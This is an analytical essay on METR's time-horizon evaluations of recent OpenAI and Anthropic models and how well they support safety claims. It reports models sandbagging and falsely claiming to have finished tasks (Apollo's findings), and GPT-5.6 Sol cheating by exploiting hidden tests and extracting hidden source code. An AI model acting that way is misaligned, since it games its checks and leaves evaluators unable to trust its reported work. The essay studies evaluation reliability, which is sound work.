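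METR could not run these programs on exactly the same tasks as its main tests, and it had spent far less time refining the compaction program than its usual one. OpenAI conceded that METR's work may not have made full use of compaction. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the same model for deception, found that compaction improved performance slightly overall but worsened it in some settings. So there is no sign of a large hidden gain from compaction, but METR had the least evidence about this feature, which is the one most likely to matter on long tasks.

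METR expected that a model like this could easily recognise a METR task as a test. It looked for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in 81 transcripts that included the model's written reasoning. Fifty came from scenarios designed to provoke misconduct, such as blackmail. Only 31 came from the kind of task that determines the horizon, and 11 of those were from an earlier version of the model. A monitor flagged seven transcripts, and METR's staff dismissed all seven as false alarms.

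METR described its evidence on this point as weak. Apollo's results, which OpenAI published in the same system card, add to the doubt. Apollo found that the model behaved deceptively about as often as GPT-5, except on specific tasks where it more often pretended to have finished or strategically sandbagged. Apollo thought this might reflect a stronger tendency to reward hack, but still judged that the model probably could not cause a catastrophe by scheming.

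A better argument against large-scale sandbagging is that several kinds of evidence agreed. The time horizon METR measured was consistent with its staff's impressions and with the model's scores on other benchmarks, including one that OpenAI's training probably resembled closely. It was also consistent with the results of two software projects that METR graded by hand. The model failed all five attempts at each, as GPT-5 had, though it got noticeably further in one attempt at the stargazing program. To fool METR, the model would have had to underperform by a consistent amount on all of these and also match the level OpenAI expected from the computing power used in training. METR knew that expected level only from OpenAI.

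### What OpenAI vouched for

METR sent OpenAI its assurance checklist on 5 November and received answers to the most critical parts five days later. METR assumed the answers were true and did not verify them.

| What OpenAI told METR | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| It had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, and no direct training pressure had taught the model to hide misaligned reasoning. | The search for sandbagging in the model's written reasoning |
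| The measured capabilities fitted trends in effective training compute, and there was no particular reason to expect the reasoning to be harder to monitor than METR would assume. | The belief that the model had not become much better at deceiving evaluators |
| It knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results, and had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. | The claim that METR had brought out most of the model's ability |
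| It did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. | The belief that the model had no easy way to tamper with the evidence |
| Confidential information about METR's assumptions. | The 20-hour bound |

An internal tool that lengthened the horizon by half might not count as a drastic improvement, so OpenAI could leave it out of these statements without saying anything false. Yet that increase would be just enough to raise METR's projection from 13 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours. The statement about "direct" pressure leaves open whether training discouraged suspicious reasoning indirectly, for instance by rewarding answers that looked clean. The whole argument depends on the 20-hour bound, and the information behind that bound is the only item that outsiders cannot assess at all.

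OpenAI also controlled the timetable. It told METR on 11 November which version of the model was final, and on 12 November that a bug might have affected that version's results and that METR should ideally run its tests again. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November, and OpenAI published its system card on 18 November. METR collected the results in its report after the bug warning, so it had only days to do so. On its results page, METR says a time horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.

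### Who could approve the report

METR did the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the report. It explained in a footnote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was for checking confidential information and intellectual property, not for approving conclusions about risk. METR said the review had not led it to change its conclusions or tone, or to make any other changes it considered problematic. It was also free to publish anything that relied only on access that had since become public.

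METR acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that drew on non-public information, so it wrote that nobody should treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". It still considered the arrangement an excellent step forward, because both sides could try out the content of outside evaluations without first negotiating a formal oversight relationship.

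There is no reason to doubt METR's account of this report. But if a developer can block alarming assessments and has no reason to block reassuring ones, the reassuring ones are weaker evidence than they would otherwise be, even when they are entirely honest. OpenAI's veto also covered the most important material. Anyone can measure a model's time horizon once the model is public, but METR's reading of the model's reasoning, its use of OpenAI's assurances and its confidence in the 20-hour bound all depended on information that OpenAI could have kept private.

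### How the forecast turned out

By the end of the six months, METR had measured three newer OpenAI models. It had also replaced its TH1.0 task suite with TH1.1, which makes the comparison with the forecast less direct. METR's estimates on the new suite are below.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI (covered by the forecast)** | | | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, re-measured | November 2025 | 3 h 57 min | 41 min |
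| GPT-5.2 (high) | December 2025 | 6 h 34 min | 55 min |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (high) | February 2026 | 6 h 30 min | 47 min |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | March 2026 | 5 h 42 min | 54 min |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | none published | none published |
| **Other developers (not covered)** | | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | 3 h 57 min | 43 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 42 min |
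| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | March 2026 | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (Anthropic) | April 2026 | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min |

The words in brackets after some OpenAI models are settings for how much reasoning the model does. Some of the figures may be slightly too high. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that on 3 March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models, which lowered them by up to 20%. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the correction, but those for Claude Opus 4.5 and some other models that METR added before March may not.

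The forecast held for OpenAI by a wide margin. Its models' longest measured horizon, 6 hours 34 minutes, is about half of 13 hours 25 minutes and a third of 20 hours. The change of suite does not alter this, because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a longer horizon on the new suite than on the old one, so a forecast METR made on the new suite would presumably have had a higher limit too. From GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to GPT-5.4, the horizon grew by a factor of about 1.4 in four months, close to the slower, seven-month trend.

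The 80% horizons were even further from worrying levels. METR had assumed they would be about a quarter of the 50% horizons, but for the three newer OpenAI models they were between a sixth and an eighth, and all were under an hour. If automating research requires reliability, these shorter horizons strengthen METR's argument, although the 80% figures are sensitive to the shape of the fitted curve.

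The result still depends on how METR treats cheating. In an AI-generated news item about METR's preliminary results for GPT-5.4, Smith gives a horizon of about 5.7 hours when attempts to manipulate the scoring count as failures. Smith attributes the model's higher score to such attempts. Under a more lenient rule, OpenAI's models would have come closer to the projected limit.

The forecast also covered any model OpenAI might develop, including unreleased ones. METR has published no horizon for GPT-5.5, which came out on 23 April. GPT-5.6 Sol followed in June, and by METR's 60-day allowance, OpenAI could have had a similar model in late April. METR estimated Sol's horizon at 11 hours 18 minutes, which was also below the projected limit, although METR did not consider the measurement robust.

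All of this is weaker support than it may seem, because METR had projected a near-worst case, and a limit that high would usually hold even if METR had misjudged the typical pace of progress. The outcome supports the claim that OpenAI's models would stay under 20 hours, but no OpenAI model came near that limit, so the outcome provides no evidence about whether 20 hours would have been safe.

Other developers' models did come near it. Claude Opus 4.6 reached almost 12 hours within three months of METR's report. Claude Mythos Preview passed 13 hours 25 minutes in April, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its current suite, so we can't tell whether it also passed 20 hours. These results don't refute METR's forecast, which made no claim about Anthropic and took its growth rates only from OpenAI's models. But someone who wants to know whether AI systems will be dangerous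 next spring cares about the most capable model from any company, which a correct forecast for OpenAI alone could miss.

METR also could not simply have extended the same calculation to Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in the same month as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In January, METR published a 50% horizon for it of 4 hours 49 minutes on the old suite, with an interval reaching up to about 21 hours. A projection from the upper end of that interval would have started above the 20-hour bound.

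## Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6: how much the number depends on tasks and statistics

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's task horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval is wide enough to include both a model weaker than GPT-5 and one that has passed METR's 20-hour bound for OpenAI's models.

In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the model's "true" horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Error bars had historically been a factor of about two in each direction, and they were growing as the newest models solved more of the task suite. METR did not believe the top of the interval. It said the suite had too few long tasks to set a confident upper limit, but that a horizon above 20 hours would be surprising given the model's other results and METR staff's experience of using the model. That judgement is sensible,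 but it rests on evidence other than the horizon, which could not have supported an inability argument for this model on its own.

Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, with an even wider interval. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

### The same models on two suites

In January 2026, METR re-measured 14 models on the TH1.1 suite. It had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised the definition or human time of another 53, mostly because the originals were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had also moved from Vivaria, its own software for running agents, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops.

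| Model | TH1.0 (95% interval) | TH1.1 (95% interval) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 min (4 to 16 min) | 3.6 min (1.6 to 7.5 min) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min (28 min to 1 h 34 min) | 1 h (32 min to 1 h 46 min) | +7% |
| o3 | 1 h 34 min (48 min to 2 h 45 min) | 2 h 1 min (1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min (1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min) | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min to 8 h) | +55% |
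| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min) | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min) | +11% |

All these values predate METR's statistical correction of March 2026. The old interval for Opus 4.5 differs slightly from the one METR first announced, presumably because each calculation redraws the tasks at random.

Opus 4.5's estimate hardly changed between METR's old task suite and its new one, but the top of its interval fell from 21 hours to 12, so the measurement was no longer compatible with a horizon above 20 hours. For the same model, an inability argument that failed in December would have passed its first step in January.

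Changing the task suite also changed comparisons between models. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old suite and 1.5 times on the new one. This difference supports Kwa's caution about such comparisons. METR treats them as more reliable than single horizons, but Kwa thinks their error bars are only a bit smaller, and that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

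The switch of software explains only a little of this rise. METR measured a horizon of 4 hours 30 minutes when it ran Opus 4.5 on the old tasks with the new software, so the new tasks account for the rise. The software mattered more for other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 122 to 164 minutes and o3 from 94 to 78, and o3's success rate was significantly higher under Vivaria, the old software. METR concluded that o3 was somewhat sensitive to the program around it. The higher value is the relevant one for an inability argument, because anyone who wants to misuse a model can choose the program that suits it best.

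### How few tasks decide a result

When METR tested Opus 4.6, even the enlarged task suite was close to its limit. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate from about 14 and a half hours to something like eight or 20. One task could therefore have raised the central estimate, not just the top of the interval, to METR's 20-hour bound.

Horizons are this sensitive because small differences in success rate correspond to large differences in hours. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that Opus 4.5 scored about 75% on the original suite, GPT-5 about 70% and o3 about 66%. Ignoring METR's weights, the five-point gap between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 is eight or nine of the 170 tasks, which was enough to double the horizon.

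Goel, who wrote the post, made a similar point about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It solved around 60% of the tasks that take a person one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it solved none of the six tasks that take two to four hours. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, and Goel suspects that Anthropic had avoided training on such material because it is dangerous. If so, the horizon understated what the model could do in other kinds of software work, and an inability argument based on it could wrongly conclude that the model lacked a capability.

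For Opus 4.6, by contrast, a few tasks raised the estimate. About 15% of the TH1.1 suite is public, including all five RE-Bench tasks, so a developer could have trained on those tasks. In METR's March 2026 analysis, the statistician Alexander Barry recalculated the horizons from the private tasks alone. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

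Nearly all of that fall came from four RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.5 had passed each of them in between 0% and 50% of its runs, while Opus 4.6 passed three of them every time and the fourth in 86% of runs. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. All four tasks involve optimising something, which Opus 4.6 also does particularly well elsewhere. Barry suspects that the result only shows how much a few tasks can matter.

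If he is right, the lower figure is a poor basis for a safety claim. RE-Bench is the part of the suite closest to AI R&D automation, so leaving it out makes the model look weaker by ignoring the work we are most worried about.

### The correction of March 2026

On 20 February, METR published its first estimate for Opus 4.6, which Becker remembered as 14 and a half hours. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the estimate fell by about a sixth, to 11 hours 59 minutes.

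The mistake was an unintended penalty on steep curves. METR chooses h, the 50% horizon, and β, the slope, so that the fitted curve makes the agent's actual results as probable as possible. The logarithm of that probability is the log-likelihood. Until March, METR was in effect maximising

C × log-likelihood − β², with C = 10

Statisticians use penalties like this, a technique called regularization, to stop a fit from following noise too closely. Here the penalty made every model's curve slightly too flat. This lowered the 50% horizons of weak models, raised those of strong ones, and generally lowered 80% horizons across all models. METR now sets C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

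The penalty pushed weak and strong models apart, so it also exaggerated the progress between them. It made the newest models' 50% horizons up to 25% too long, which is a cautious error in a safety claim. The error in the 80% horizons was dangerous because it made the models look less reliable than they were.

After finding one mistake, Barry looked for other choices that might have distorted the results. He focused on Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time and was therefore the most sensitive to such choices. METR gives some of his results only as percentages, and the entries marked "about" below are calculated from those percentages.

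| Treatment of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected estimate | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes scored as a pass | 9 h | over 2 h |
| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Human times capped at 8 hours | about 10 to 11 h | little change |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
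| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

All six alternatives lower the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon rises in three of them and falls in the two that leave out the public tasks.

### Why failing easy tasks lengthens the horizon

For the second row of the table, Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. The altered model does at least as well as the real one on every task, yet its 50% horizon is a quarter shorter.

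This happens because a failure lowers the log-likelihood more when the curve predicted a higher chance of success. If the curve gives an agent a 50% chance on a task and the agent fails, the log-likelihood drops by about 0.7. If the curve gives it a 99.9% chance, the drop is about 6.9. A few failures on trivial tasks therefore count heavily against any curve that predicts near-certain success on them. The fit has to predict more failures on short tasks, and with only two parameters it can do this only by flattening the whole curve.

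A flatter curve also falls more slowly as tasks get longer, so it predicts more successes on long tasks. Most models fail many long tasks, which keeps the curve low there. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and the suite has none longer than 30 hours, so there is very little data to keep its curve low for long tasks. As a result, the curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

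The slope β, calculated from each curve's 50% and 80% horizons, is about 0.6 for the real results and about 0.95 for the altered ones.

| Human time for the task | Success rate, actual results | Success rate, short tasks all passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 89% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 53% |
| 20 hours | 42% | 32% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

A few failures on tasks of under 15 minutes thus raise the model's predicted success on a 20-hour task by ten percentage points, although they provide no evidence about its ability to do such a long task.

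METR tried several ways to address the problem. One version caps the predicted success rate at 99.5%, on the reasoning that people also make mistakes on trivial tasks. Others use curves that approach 100% more slowly, or drop the formula and average the results of tasks of similar length. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons varied across these methods by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of about two. The estimates for most other models varied less.

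To compare the versions, Barry left out one family of related tasks at a time, refitted each curve and checked how well it predicted the results on the omitted tasks. The version with a single slope for all models predicted best. Under that version, Opus 4.6's time horizon is about 8 hours 20 minutes, which is some evidence that the official figure of 12 hours is too high.

Nguyen and Fithian improved on the single-slope version with a flexible curve that is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. It predicted results on held-out tasks better on all 12 of their measures. But they found most of the gain among models of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons lie between 2 and 15 minutes. For some of those models, the new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the flexible and single-slope curves almost coincide, so the flat stretch alone does not change the 50%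 horizons of Opus 4.5 or 4.6 much.

Their finding matters more for later models. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising steadily with human time beyond the suite's 30 hours. If difficulty levels off again between, say, 20 and 100 hours, a small gain in ability would raise a model's time horizon across that whole range. A safety margin that looks large in hours would then give little protection.

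The ranking of models is much more robust than their horizons in hours. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the results matched METR's horizons almost exactly. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) reports that, for a set of mathematical programming puzzles, a different curve gave closely matching rankings and horizons of comparable size. It treats the fitted horizons as summaries specific to one benchmark, dependent on the kind of task and the choice of human baseline. Such summaries are enough to show which model is stronger, but an inability argument compares the horizon with a threshold in hours, so it depends on the number of hours itself.

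### Noise in the human times

The fit treats the human time for each task as exact. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of staff estimates within a factor of about four. The times for the longest tasks are mostly staff estimates.

Random errors in METR's ratings of task length do not cancel out at the top of the scale, where some tasks have long ratings only because someone overestimated them. If an agent completes an eight-hour task that METR has rated at 20 hours, the fit counts it as a success at 20 hours. This noise probably makes the strongest models' 50% horizons too long. It makes 80% horizons too short, because failing a long task that METR has rated as short looks like unreliability on short tasks.

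Barry could not remove the noise from the human times, so he estimated its effect using simulation and extrapolation (SIMEX). He multiplied the times by random factors, refitted the curve 200 times at each level of added noise, and measured how the horizon changed. He then extended the trend back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6 this gave a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the official estimate. The reduction was between 25 and 40% across the private and full sets of tasks and several forms of the logistic curve with a separate slope for each model.

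This result is very uncertain. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contain, the effect on the horizon ranged from nothing to an increase of 150%. METR cannot rule out that the right correction is zero or 60%. A cruder check, capping every task at eight hours, lowered recent models' 50% horizons by only 10 to 15%. Some of those horizons still exceeded eight hours, so a few greatly exaggerated ratings cannot explain the long horizons.

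Barry also assumed that the errors follow a log-normal distribution, in which very large errors are rare. Korenblit, a data science undergraduate who re-analysed the raw human times, found that a distribution with heavier tails fitted the data better, because large errors were considerably more common than a log-normal predicts. These large errors also tended to make the times too long. Nobody has shown that staff estimates err in the same way, but if they do, more of the longest tasks may be rated too long than Barry's adjustment allows for.

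Other choices about human times push the horizon up or down by convention. Kwa lists three:

- Treating a failed human attempt of six hours as evidence that the task takes longer than six hours, instead of ignoring it, would lengthen the tasks, and with them the horizons.
- Averaging the successful times with the ordinary mean instead of the geometric one would make them about 25% longer.
- Measuring against the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would shorten the horizons, because they would be faster than METR's contractors.

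The first two matter because they go against the trend of Barry's results. Someone who based a safety claim on the lower horizons from his analysis but left METR's treatment of failed attempts unchanged would be choosing only the corrections that support the claim.

METR's staff may also consistently overestimate or underestimate the length of long tasks. Adjusting for random noise can't account for this kind of error, which would affect strong models but barely affect weak ones. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that METR could then be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

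Definitions that depend more on the human baseline are even more fragile. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* discusses one that sets the horizon at the task length where the agent's success curve meets the human one. With METR's existing baselines, Opus 4.5's horizon is an absurd 444 billion minutes. If well-paid people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, it would be 35.9 minutes. METR's definition avoids swings of this size because it uses people only to set the length of a task.

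### The dispute over 80% horizons

Safety arguments also use the 80% horizon as a measure of reliability. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argued that METR overstates this horizon by roughly a factor of ten.

Moss used a method from educational testing in which each task has its own difficulty and length predicts only the average. This allows two versions of the 80% horizon. The "typical" horizon is the length at which an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it completes 80% of all tasks of that length. The marginal horizon is the one that matters in practice, because nobody knows in advance whether a task is unusually hard.

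The two differ because success rates cannot go above 100%. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of succeeding at a task of average difficulty. If half of all tasks of that length are harder and it has a 40% chance on them, and half are easier and it has a 96% chance, its average success rate is only 68%. This effect disappears at 50%, because a harder task lowers the chance by as much as an easier one raises it. Moss found that tasks of equal length vary so much in difficulty that the marginal 80% horizon of the best models was only about six minutes.

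Kwa and Barry replied in the comments that METR's method is already closer to the marginal version. METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, so the data include unusually hard tasks, which flatten the curve. Moss withdrew the claim that METR computes the typical horizon, but doubted that it computes a true marginal one.

The disagreement about the number remained. For what Kwa took to be Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss's model gave about 110 minutes under the typical definition and 5 under the marginal one. Barry's similar model also used the marginal definition, but its 80% horizons for recent models were about twice METR's. Barry's best guess was that his results differed from Moss's because of how each handled tasks that no person had completed under timed conditions. Moss counted errors in the staff's estimates for these tasks as real differences in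 difficulty, while Barry modeled estimated and timed tasks separately.

Barry's approach seems better for this purpose, because a bad guess about a task's length does not make an agent less reliable. But two careful models of nearly the same data give 80% horizons that differ by more than a factor of ten, one above METR's figure and one below it. An inability argument should not rely on the 80% horizon until someone resolves the disagreement, and if it does use one, it should use the higher estimate.

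### From a corrected estimate to a safety claim

METR responds that most of these problems are smaller than the uncertainty it already reports. Barry found that reasonable alternatives generally stay inside the 95% intervals, and he considers the choice of tasks a larger source of error than any choice of statistics. For Opus 4.6, the alternative estimates do stay inside the interval, though sometimes only just. Using private tasks alone, adjusting for noise and capping success at 99.5% gives 5 hours 9 minutes, and the interval starts at about 5 hours.

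That reply works well for a chart of long-term progress, where a factor-of-two error barely matters. The choice of curve also makes little difference to such a chart. Goel had suspected that the exponential trend came from the logistic curve, but a METR staff member replaced the curve with a crude straight-line fit and still found exponential growth.

Staying inside an interval of 5 to 66 hours does little to support a safety claim, because most of that range lies above 20 hours. Barry's corrections do help, since they suggest that the whole interval is too high. But if the combination of private tasks and noise adjustment is right, and the top of the interval shrinks in proportion to the estimate, the top would still be about 29 hours. A steeper curve might lower it further, but these corrections alone do not show that Opus 4.6 was below the bound METR had used for OpenAI.

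The corrections greatly change how long a claim could last. A horizon that doubles every four months grows from 12 hours to 20 in about three months, but takes between seven and eight months to reach 20 hours from 5 hours 20 minutes. Whether a six-month assurance based on the central estimate holds would therefore depend on which tasks METR includes and how it adjusts for noise.

Any such calculation also assumes a rate of growth. Moss fitted four growth curves to the TH1.1 results: a steady exponential, two that can accelerate and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well. The steady exponential reaches a 50% horizon of one working month in September 2028, on average, and one of the accelerating curves reaches it in November 2027. Kwa objected that the alternatives would probably fit the years before 2023 badly. Moss then added the older data, and the four curves still fitted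 about equally well.

The choice of curve matters less over six months than over several years, because the curves are similar for the recent past and diverge gradually. But METR's bootstrap projection for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used a constant rate of growth, so it would be too low if growth is accelerating. That error would make a safety claim look stronger than it is, unlike the errors that inflate the 50% horizon.

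## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol: when the test gives no upper limit

An inability argument needs an upper limit on what a model can do. Between March and June 2026, METR evaluated two models whose upper limits it could not establish with its task suite. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed too few of the long tasks for METR to cap the estimate. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that its 50% horizon could be either 11 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating.

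### Mythos Preview reaches the top of the suite

METR had access to an early version of Mythos Preview for a limited time in March. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR found a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a person 16 hours or longer. METR called measurements in this range "unstable and less meaningful" than those in ranges with more tasks, and it gives no precise figures above 16 hours.

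"At least 16 hours" is a lower limit, so it can support an argument that the model is capable, but not an argument that it is too weak to be dangerous. The interval's upper end is 55 hours, but the longest task in the suite takes 30 hours, so that figure comes from extending the fitted curve beyond all the data.

Lee explains that METR needs both tasks a model can solve and tasks it can't, because together they bracket its ability. For Mythos Preview, very little was left of the upper bracket. METR's figures for the model, 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%, imply a slope β of about 0.84. With that slope, the fitted curve gives these success rates for a model with a horizon of 16 hours and for one with a horizon of 55:

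| Human time for the task | Horizon of 16 hours | Horizon of 55 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 60% | 81% |
| 20 hours | 45% | 70% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 63% |

On five tasks of about 20 hours each, the weaker model would pass two or three and the stronger one three or four, so one lucky or unlucky result could hide the whole difference. The 26 tasks between 8 and 16 hours help more, since the two models would differ by about five passes there. But the lengths of those tasks are mostly estimates.

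METR says the suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones. That is plausible, because such a model would pass nearly every task. The result would show that the new model is stronger, but not how many hours of work it can do.

The suite stopped supporting METR's 20-hour bound well before any model scored 16 hours. When METR (2026) introduced the enlarged suite in January, the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval was 2.3 times the central estimate. At that ratio, the whole interval fits under 20 hours only if the estimate is below about 8 hours 40 minutes. For Opus 4.6, the ratio was about 5.5.

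### The ceiling METR had estimated

In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a lower bound on the longest horizon that the old suite could legitimately measure. It used a composite of the best agents, which had a horizon of about ten hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. METR warned that these figures were biased upward, because the composite takes whichever agent was luckiest on each task and may include runs in which the agent cheated.

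METR did not think anyone could build a composite agent that came close to this performance with only one attempt per task. About four months later, Mythos Preview scored at least 16 hours without any such selection. The comparison is loose because METR had doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more. But while the extra tasks narrowed the intervals, they did not much raise the longest horizon the suite could reliably measure. METR stopped trusting the larger suite at 16 hours, and the composite had scored 15 hours 35 minutes on the smaller one.

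METR could have expected this. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on the enlarged suite, less than two doublings below 16 hours. With a doubling time of four months, horizons would have reached 16 hours in a little over six months. METR was already building longer tasks but did not have them ready for Mythos Preview. Newsroom America reports that METR's November 2026 update includes tasks far longer than the original ones.

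### Could other evidence cap Mythos Preview?

Two outside analysts estimated Mythos Preview's horizon from other test results, and their estimates differ by more than a factor of five. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, combined models' scores on many benchmarks into a single measure of ability, compared it with METR's horizons for 19 models, and predicted 16 hours. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* started from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, added the large jump in capability it attributed to Mythos Preview, and estimated 87 hours.

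Donahue published his estimate before METR's, and the two figures match. But METR's is a lower limit, so the match doesn't confirm his. His curve fits 14 recent models closely, with an R² of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect fit). However, none of those models had a horizon much above 12 hours, so the fit can't show that the same relationship holds for longer horizons.

Forecasting AI Futures adds that Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that Anthropic rates at more than 40 hours for a human expert, and infers that its horizon probably exceeds 40 hours. Three tasks are too few to show this. With the slope used above, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would have about a 32% chance of completing a 40-hour task, and would complete at least two out of three nearly a quarter of the time. So the other evidence fits both a model just above the old ceiling and one several times stronger.

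A safety argument could use the 80% horizon instead, since the suite still has plenty of tasks around that length. If the dangers require reliability, a model that becomes unreliable on tasks of more than about three hours may still be some way from posing them. But this is the figure on which METR's staff and outside statisticians disagree most. It was also rising quickly. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about 2.7 times that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two months earlier.

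### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had trouble deciding which results to count. METR (2026) published its evaluation on 26 June, before OpenAI released the model widely. OpenAI had given METR access to the final version, to a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), and to the model's raw reasoning.

Sol cheated in several ways. In some intermediate submissions, it included exploits that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had run with the same agent program.

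| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Discarded | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Counted as successes | over 270 h | none given |

Counting cheating as success instead of failure raised Sol's horizon more than twentyfold, compared with about 40% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

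Discarding the attempts in which an agent cheated also distorts the result. Suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two honestly and cheats successfully on the other five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if those five attempts are discarded, which leaves only five tasks. An agent probably cheats most where honest work is hardest, so the discarded tasks are mostly those that would have shown its limits.

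For Sol, discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several long tasks. Tasks near the agent's horizon most affect where the curve crosses 50%, because a very easy or very hard task has a nearly certain result whichever estimate is right. Without several of the suite's few long tasks, METR had little data to keep the curve from extending to thousands of hours.

If we count cheating as failure, we assume that the agent could not have done any of the tasks it cheated on honestly, and if we count it as success, we assume that it could have done all of them. So if METR caught all the cheating, Sol's honest horizon is between 11.3 hours and some figure above 270 hours, and the small number of tasks adds further uncertainty. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives the low end of that range. This is a sensible way to avoid rewarding cheating when comparing models, but an inability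 argument needs the high end.

How we should score cheating also depends on the danger. When the concern is AI R&D automation, there is reason to count cheating as failure, because an agent that tampers with an experiment's score has not done any research and leaves researchers with more to check. For rogue replication, getting around a computer system's restrictions is part of the dangerous skill, so scoring a successful exploit as zero can hide some of the ability that the evaluation is meant to find.

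METR notes that prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Closing the loopholes, stating the rules more clearly and rerunning the affected tasks might give a better measurement, but that is hard to do in the short time before a release.

Press reports ranked the models anyway. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* concluded that Mythos Preview still led, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* put Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6. Both rankings depend on counting all of Sol's cheating as failure. Even then, Sol's interval of 5 to 40 hours overlaps with most of Mythos Preview's interval.

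### How METR still reached a conclusion about Sol

METR concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI R&D. It also concluded that Sol did not reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy, which is one level above High. Its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, together with the long-term trend in AI capabilities, suggest that Sol is not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks.
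2. The best existing models cannot fully automate AI R&D.

METR states the first premise and leaves the second implicit.

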